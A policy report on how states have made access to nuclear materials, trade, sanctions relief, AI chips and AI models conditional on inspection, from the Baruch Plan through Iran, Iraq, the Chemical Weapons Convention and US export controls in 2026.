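Baruch concentrated on removing the Security Council veto over punishment for violations. His critics, including Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a veto could not stop the other powers from fighting. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise.

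The order of the steps caused a more serious dispute. Under Baruch's plan, control would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

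The consultants' report already had this problem. Barnard and colleagues made control of raw materials the first task, which required surveyors to enter other countries early. They also noted that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have the plants on its soil and would be "in a favorable position". They left the timetable for American bombs to the negotiators, reasoning that timing affected whether states would accept the plan, not whether it would work.

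Inspection also carried a military risk for the Soviet Union, since a list of its atomic sites would also serve as a list of targets. Some American generals favoured a preventive attack during these years. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot called for the United States to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept Baruch's plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan and none voted against it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments understood the abstentions as a veto, because control without the Soviet Union was pointless. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the commission dissolved in 1952 and that the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

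### Why the negotiations failed

The consultants' original plan would have met the same objection as Baruch's, because it also asked the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, chose advisers who knew no more, and concentrated on the veto. A more skilful negotiator might have kept the talks going for longer.

Probably neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement that the other could accept. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946 American officials had lost hope in international control and were negotiating for propaganda, as were the Soviets. Many of them also expected the American monopoly to last. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had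 run the wartime bomb project, wrote that Soviet industry lacked the precision and the skilled people to match it.

A deeper explanation for the failure of atomic control would hold even if both governments had been sincere. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, the United States needed to see a great deal of Soviet territory and industry. From the same access, the United States would also have learned where to strike and how weak its rival was. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any form of monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

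They conclude that the plans had more than enough reasons to fail, and that clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have saved them. Success would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides or a Soviet Union content with junior status. This judgment rests on one case, and they acknowledge that much less historical work exists on the Soviet side. The case also cannot show how much the conflict between openness and security mattered by itself, because the governments' bad faith would have been enough to make the talks fail.

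Zaidi and Dafoe studied these negotiations for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They found that when a technology is frightening, officials can support proposals that would normally look naive, but that this support may be cynical and brief. AI seemed to them harder to control in some ways because private companies build it, it is already in wide economic use, and its dangers are less obvious than those of a bomb that had destroyed two cities. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and that their interests were less completely opposed.

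The occupying powers did not have to resolve the conflict between openness and security in the Ruhr, because they already had troops in Germany and could inspect a steelworks without its consent. When they later needed German cooperation, France and West Germany stood to gain from a common market and feared the same opponent, so each could open its industry without exposing itself to an enemy. With atomic plants, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union were each other's main enemy, and neither could compel the other to open up first.

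## What happened when states had to admit inspectors to obtain materials, trade or relief from sanctions?

States mostly admitted inspectors when they needed something others were withholding, had no other source for it, and expected to get it in return. India opened most of its power reactors to inspectors so that it could buy foreign uranium. Iran accepted unusually close inspection in 2015 to escape sanctions, but by late 2026 it was admitting inspectors to only one nuclear site, despite renewed sanctions and a naval blockade. Iraq's case was stranger, because it had got rid of nearly all its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but never convinced the Security Council that they were gone.

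### Nuclear supply and the power to suspend it

The IAEA's founders expected the Agency to supply nuclear material as well as inspect it. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, its founding treaty, a country that receives help with a nuclear project must give inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for the material. Inspectors report any violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board tells the country to correct the violation and informs the UN Security Council.

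The Board may suspend assistance and call for the return of material and equipment only if the state fails to correct the problem "within a reasonable time". The Statute thus lets assistance continue until the Board has found a violation and given the state a chance to remedy it, whereas Popper wanted use to stop on suspicion. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority.

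The Agency has suspended assistance only a few times, partly because it has little to withhold. Countries with nuclear technology preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, which left the Agency mainly with training and small technical projects. In 1981 its General Conference cut off technical assistance to Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor, not for refusing an inspection. In 2007 the Board froze or reduced 22 of Iran's about 55 projects to comply with Security Council sanctions.

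North Korea is the clearest case of the Agency suspending assistance over access. In February 1993, the Agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding waste from undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Board found a violation in April but did not suspend assistance until June 1994, sixteen months after the request, and it exempted medical projects. North Korea left the Agency three days later. It lost little, since it made its plutonium from its own uranium in a reactor it had built itself.

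A larger reward had more effect. In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants under Agency monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The suppliers would deliver the key reactor parts only after the Agency had resolved its questions about North Korea's past plutonium production. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

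States that sell nuclear goods have more to withhold than the Agency does, but at first their customers could find other sources. A 1978 American law required buyers of reactor fuel to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, and in 1982 it agreed with the United States that France would supply the Tarapur power station instead. South Africa responded to an earlier American cut-off by enriching its own fuel.

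In 1992, the main exporters made safeguards on all nuclear activities a common condition of sale, which closed most of these gaps. India's mines could not meet its demand for uranium, so by 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity. That year, sixteen years after setting the condition, the exporters made an exception for India, which agreed in return to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. India had put 14 power reactors under safeguards by 2014, but it kept its bombs and chose which reactors stayed closed to inspectors.

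### Iraq and the proof of absence

The United Nations banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 said the ban would stay in place until Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. The Agency handled the nuclear work, and a new UN commission handled the rest. Other countries would be free to buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. The inspectors reported to the Council, where any one of the five permanent members could keep the ban in force by vetoing a decision to lift it.

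That summer, Iraq handed over part of its arsenal and secretly destroyed much of the rest. The resolution required inspectors to supervise the destruction, but Iraq hoped to hide that some of the weapons had ever existed. It admitted the secret destruction in 1992 but denied until July 1995 that it had made biological weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then gave the inspectors a huge collection of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm.

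The inspectors worked out what might remain by a kind of bookkeeping:

weapons unaccounted for = weapons made or imported − weapons used − weapons whose destruction inspectors could confirm

Anything that Iraq had destroyed without inspectors present remained unaccounted for unless records or debris could confirm what had happened to it. The method worked well for large, numbered objects, and inspectors accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. It worked badly for chemical and biological agents, because nobody knew exactly how much Iraq had produced. In February 2003 Hans Blix, then the chief UN inspector, warned the Security Council not to conclude that about 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent existed merely because Iraq could not account for it, but said he could not rule it out either.

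Iraq had destroyed the evidence of its compliance along with the weapons. By then it was digging up fragments of old bombs and proposing to measure anthrax residue in the soil where it said it had poured the anthrax away. Blix doubted that such tests would show how much had been poured there twelve years earlier.

Iraq also had less and less reason to expect a reward for complying. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq could also soften the effect of the sanctions by smuggling oil. In December 1998 the inspectors left just before American and British bombing, and press reports soon revealed that the United States had used their commission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. For almost four years after that, no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq under the commission's mandate.

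The Council offered Iraq more precise terms in resolution 1284 of December 1999. If Iraq co-operated "in all respects" for 120 days after a strengthened monitoring system was running, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days, and could then renew the suspension. The sanctions would return on the fifth working day after an adverse report from the inspectors, unless the Council decided otherwise. This came close to conditional use, because relief depended on continuing co-operation and lapsed by default. But the Council was now offering to suspend sanctions, whereas in resolution 687 it had promised to end the oil ban. Russia, China and France abstained, and Iraq rejected the resolution.

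Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, as American troops were gathering in the region. They had access to sites across the country and supervised the destruction of dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, before the inspectors had finished.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. The nuclear programme had also ended that year. The Group found only a small number of old chemical munitions, and no stockpile. It concluded that Saddam had wanted to be free of sanctions and later rebuild some of his weapons, and that he had left it unclear what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran. Fear inside the government made Iraq's accounts less reliable. A leading Iraqi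 biologist told investigators that her colleagues had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and did not dare admit it.

Sanctions and inspection had therefore largely disarmed Iraq without convincing other governments that it was disarmed. South Africa also destroyed its weapons in secret, but it was more convincing afterwards. It dismantled six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991 and admitted their existence only in 1993. It then gave the Agency its production records and let inspectors visit any site they wished, and it had no enemy it wanted to leave unsure whether it still had weapons. The Agency found no sign that South Africa's account was incomplete.

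### Iran's timetable and the return of sanctions

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The relief began in January 2016, on the day the Agency confirmed that Iran had completed the first steps. These included removing about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The relief came quickly compared with the other cases, and Iran knew exactly what it had to do to get it.

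The agreement also set a deadline for disputes over undeclared sites. If the Agency asked to visit one and Iran objected, they had 14 days to find another way to resolve the concern. A commission of the eight parties then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it:

14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

The commission needed only five votes to require access, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together overrule Russia, China and Iran. Critics complained that Iran could clean a site in 24 days. Iran would have risked detection if it had tried this with uranium, because inspectors found traces of it in 2019 at a Tehran warehouse that Iran had emptied months earlier. But Iran could have removed documents and computers by lorry on the first night.

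No publicly known dispute reached a commission vote. The United States had already left the agreement when a serious dispute arose in 2020, and Iran kept inspectors out of two suspected sites for seven months.

The Security Council had made sure that no permanent member could veto the return of sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-performance, sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Iran's friends on the Council therefore could not block the sanctions, but the arrangement did not protect Iran from a party that abandoned the agreement. In 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, even though the Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits a year later. In February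 2021 it also ended the additional inspections that had let the Agency visit undeclared places.

On 12 June 2025, the Agency's Board found Iran in violation of its safeguards obligations because it had failed to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. In July, Iran passed a law suspending co-operation.

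Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure on 28 August. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections would resume, but the Europeans did not think Iran had met their terms. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and six earlier Security Council resolutions came back into force at the end of September. Russia and China called the procedure invalid. The UN sanctions also had less effect than they would have had in 2016, because Iran had already been under much heavier American sanctions for seven years.

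Access still improved briefly. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had not hit. On 20 November the Board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement. On 26 February 2026, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, was in Geneva advising American and Iranian negotiators on verification. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days later.

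A memorandum signed in June 2026 offered Iran an end to the American naval blockade, the release of frozen oil funds and the removal of sanctions, according to The Business Times' *Iran tells US to prove it wants peace by lifting blockade*. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but the memorandum collapsed within a month. Krauss (2026), in *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, traces the breakdown to a dispute over tolls and control of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The inspectors lost their opening because of that dispute, which shows the risk of making inspection part of a larger settlement.

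The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, fifteen months after it found the violation. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral needed a separate resolution, and that Russia and China could veto any Council action. When the Council met on the matter in October, both voted against adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

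Grossi told the Board in November that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The Agency could not say what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It did not know the precise location of one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, because it had cancelled a planned visit when the bombing started. *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quoted Western officials who cited intelligence that much of the uranium was probably deep inside a mountain near Natanz.

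Iran has given several reasons for its refusal. Its ambassador to the Agency said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", while its president said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The four Western powers, citing Grossi, replied that no technical obstacle remained. At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief said that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on* (2026). On 1 December, President Trump said that the United States no longer wanted a peace agreement in any form, according to *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* in the Russian magazine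 Эксперт. If he meant it, Iran could no longer end the blockade by admitting inspectors.

Bomb damage cannot fully explain why Iran shut inspectors out, because Iran also closed research reactors and laboratories that the June 2025 strikes had missed. Unlike those sites, Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, which the NPT allows Russia to supply only if the reactor is under safeguards. Iran may keep Bushehr open to inspectors because it needs the fuel. It also has less to hide at a Russian-built power station, and the published record does not show which reason matters more.

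### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets its members get inspectors into a suspected site much faster. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The Convention's Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members (at least 31) vote to do so within 12 hours.

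The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. After they arrive, it has 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and 108 hours to let them inside. With the minimum notice, up to five days can pass between the warning and the search. The inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles while they wait. They then have 84 hours on site unless the state agrees to more. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. Most of these measures do little to hinder a search for nerve gas, but logging off the computers at a data centre would hide what the inspectors had come to see.

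No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected site, and it risks a counter-accusation. If inspectors find nothing in 84 hours, the suspect can claim innocence. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke these inspections against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The United States also weakened the Convention's rule with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty allows no such refusal.

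The Convention's trade rules have had a more visible effect. Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 the ban has also covered a second list, which includes weapons ingredients with some commercial uses. Members may sell non-members a third list of common industrial chemicals if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful. The ban applies to every country that hasn't joined, so nobody has to decide whether a particular country is suspect. During the ratification debate in the United States, the country's chemical industry warned that staying out could cost it as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

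Trade was only one of the arguments in that debate, so the industry's warning does not prove that the ban decided the vote. Egypt, Israel and North Korea, the states with the strongest military reasons to stay out, have never become full members despite the ban. The rule is also weaker than conditional use, because a country regains its trade when it joins and keeps it even if others suspect it of cheating.

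Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus nearly led to an American strike. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction but concealed part of its programme, and used sarin again in 2017. Other members still did not demand a challenge inspection, relying instead on special investigations. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote, but this changed nothing in Syria. Inspectors began to get wider access in 2025, after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad and the new government invited the inspectors in.

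### Why some states opened up

India bought French fuel while it could and compromised when the exporters acted together, and North Korea needed nothing that the Agency supplied. But need alone was not enough to make states cooperate. Iraq in the 1990s and Iran in 2026 both suffered enormous economic damage, but their governments could pass much of it on to their people. Both governments also had reason to doubt that cooperating would end the pressure. Iran had cooperated far more in January 2016, when the Agency's report brought sanctions relief the same day.

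The states that held out longest also had the most to fear from what inspectors might see, as the Soviet Union had in 1946. The same fear arose in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, since each visit was also an opportunity to spy. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. India had less to fear because it could keep its military plants closed to inspectors. Iran's declared sites had already been bombed twice, both times during negotiations.

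Military threats got inspectors into Iraq in 2002 and Syria in 2013, when each government could still hope to avoid an attack by complying. After Iran was attacked, inspectors lost most of the access they still had there. Iraq's experience also gives a suspected state little reason to admit inspectors, since the invasion went ahead before the inspectors had finished. There are few cases, and need, distrust and fear of attack overlap in most of them, so they cannot show how much each mattered. In none of them did a hostile, undefeated state open its most sensitive military sites because someone withheld its supplies.

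## Do governments already make access to AI chips and models conditional on checks?

The United States makes some access conditional on checks. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to foreign companies whose governments prevent American officials from checking how the companies use American goods. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, then lifted the order after a review. But most American conditions apply when chips are bought, and chips usually keep running after they arrive.

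### When a host government blocks a check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sends officials abroad on "end-use checks" to confirm that buyers are genuine and use American goods as they promised. Officials make some of these visits before BIS grants a licence and others after delivery, when they may ask to see the goods or papers showing what became of them.

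The official often needs the host government to arrange the visit, and that government can block it without openly refusing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes agencies that do not answer requests or will not schedule a check promptly.

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a memorandum that set deadlines. As a summary on JD Supra explains, officials must be able to carry out a check within 60 days of asking for it. If they cannot, BIS begins to place the company on its Unverified List. When the host government is to blame, the listing starts another period of 60 days, after which BIS begins to place the company on the much harsher Entity List. The shortest time from the request to that last step is therefore

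60 days + 60 days = 120 days

BIS can put a company on the Unverified List because it could not confirm that the company is reliable, even without evidence of wrongdoing. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for shipments to that company, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. For a company on the Entity List, exporters need a licence for any goods specified in its entry, which can be everything that American export rules cover.

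BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day of the memorandum, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and ShanghaiTech University. It removed nine others that it had verified, including the drug manufacturer Wuxi Biologics. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second period began that day for organisations already on the list, so it ended on 6 December.

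At least some checks then went ahead, and in December BIS removed another 27 entities after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. BIS added YMTC to the Entity List that month but gave a different reason, the risk that it would supply blacklisted companies such as Huawei. BIS moved several Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow kept preventing checks.

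This is the closest working example of Popper's rule, because trade stops before anyone has proved a violation and resumes when the suspect lets the inspectors in. Unlike under Popper's rule, a listed laboratory can keep using the equipment it has, although it has trouble buying more American equipment. The timetable also suits machine tools better than AI chips, because a large data centre could complete many training runs in the 120 days before BIS starts on its stronger measure.

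The company also suffers for a decision its government made. BIS admits that a company may pose a significant risk through circumstances outside its control. This puts pressure on the government through its companies, which works only if the government cares about their trade. Getting off the Entity List is harder than getting on it, because the committee of officials from several departments that manages the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

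### Conditions on buying AI chips

In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered foreign data centres a way to buy advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme for approved users to these data centres, with the aim of building "trusted ecosystems". Applicants had to pass what BIS called a thorough review. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024), BIS could ask for detailed information about an operator's customers, security and compliance procedures, and the host country also had to give assurances. The programme's general terms also required approved users to accept visits by American officials.

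An operator that expected to keep buying chips would have had a continuing reason to admit inspectors. But BIS abolished the programme for data centres in November 2026, when it formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That rule, which BIS never enforced, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

The replacement relies more on who owns a data centre. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, though they must report to BIS monthly, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American ownership makes it easier for a US court to reach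 the people responsible, but inspectors cannot use it to determine what the chips are doing.

The United States has dealt with the Gulf states through separate agreements. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. In July 2026, it went further for the United Arab Emirates with a measure that made it possible for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The November rule then set a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

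An approved Gulf buyer has a lot to lose by breaking its promises, because it will want newer chips within a few years. But that dependence also lets the US government change the terms for reasons unrelated to inspection. If a buyer expects political shifts to decide its supply, it has less reason to think openness will protect it, which was part of Iran's difficulty after 2018.

The United States relaxed its rules on chip exports to China in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), American officials consider sales of certain chips case by case, including Nvidia's H200, which is closely related to the H100. Among other conditions, production for China must not divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The recipient must show that its security procedures are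 adequate, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance. Exporters must also list any customers in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

The laboratory test can establish that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but control over its later use depends on the buyer's promises and the exporter's enquiries. These conditions may now matter little, because Nvidia cannot threaten to stop sales it has already ended. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in December 2026 that the company had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

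### Chips that have already arrived

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. After the United States tightened its controls in the early 2020s, chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply, and data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this arrangement as apparently lawful at the time, at least as BIS enforced the rules. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer.

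The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's speed. An H100 counts for nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is roughly

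12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

which matches the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took from TechCrunch. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, and says that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. It is still enough for serious work. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training runs in their draft treaty. At the same speed per chip, 750 would need just over two weeks. An operator cannot escape the limit by dividing the work, because BIS adds together the compute of separate sites that pool their resources.

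Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS now presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. A data centre with poor records therefore risks losing its next shipment even if it is honest. The only customers exempt from the licence requirement are those using the compute for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter must report these arrangements.

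BIS also applied the rule to chips already in place, which is the closest the American rules come to a condition on use. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs permission, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that this can bring hardware under a new requirement because its use has changed.

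Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cannot switch off the machines, so it backs its ban by threatening the operator's future supply of chips. That threat is serious for a company that rents out the latest chips and must keep replacing them, but weak for an operator that already has all the chips it needs for one large project.

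The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill but it did not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule without it. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already covered some remote access, for instance where a Chinese company rents more than half of a data centre's compute, and it advises companies that broke those rules to report themselves. Operators who relied on its earlier advice have reason to find this unfair. Companies also have less reason to be open when the rules are unclear, because they may admit to a violation by disclosing something they believed was lawful.

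### How far the checks reach

BIS has few people to carry out these checks. In early 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It carries out a little over a thousand checks in a typical year, and these cover every kind of controlled goods, not just chips. With so few staff, BIS can check a sample of declared buyers but cannot keep watch on a data centre.

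Smugglers can also avoid checks entirely. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that workers for the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company at warehouses in the United States. An officer visiting a declared buyer would not have found out about these chips, because the paperwork did not show them being exported as Nvidia products. A criminal investigation in the United States uncovered the scheme.

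Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with business ties to Nvidia, has drawn more attention to the issue. American officials have been investigating the company for export violations. Republican senator Pete Ricketts cited Nvidia's relationship with it when he called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). China's foreign ministry has rejected related espionage allegations as unfounded.

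By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips in the annual defence bill, though none had become law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that such tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers that rent out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits.

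Tracking would help most with smuggling, since a missing or displaced chip could prompt a visit. It would not reveal what a chip in the right building was computing or stop it from running. Stopping it would require something like an operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless renewed.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell series, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months, and would also restrict remote access by Chinese companies. The version introduced in the House would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then have blocked a sale by enacting a joint resolution. While the block on sales lasts, a Chinese buyer could not gain access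 to those chips by admitting inspectors, so the block is closer to an export ban than to conditional use.

Under the Match Act, the United States would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines, and then impose its own restrictions on what their companies sell to China. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would require them to get American permission. Because the machines need regular maintenance, this requirement would give Washington some influence over those China already has. No comparable rule applies to AI chips, which can run for years without a visit from the manufacturer.

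### The suspension of Fable 5

In the clearest American case of stopping something already in use, the government restricted access to two AI models but left the data centres running. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the version for general users. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had released it to far fewer customers.

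The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. It complied with the order but disputed the government's reasoning, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. The Commerce Department acted under its export-control powers. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

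Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to separate its customers by nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The suspension could take effect abruptly because customers reach the models through Anthropic's systems. If Anthropic had published the models for download, people could have kept running their own copies.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Anthropic said the government was allowing it to provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department had first reviewed the national security concerns. Howard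 Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said his department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

This sequence resembles conditional use more closely than any of the chip rules do. The government stopped the models on a suspicion that Anthropic disputed, and restored them once it was satisfied. It could do this because Anthropic is an American company and had to obey. It could not stop a Chinese developer's model in the same way.

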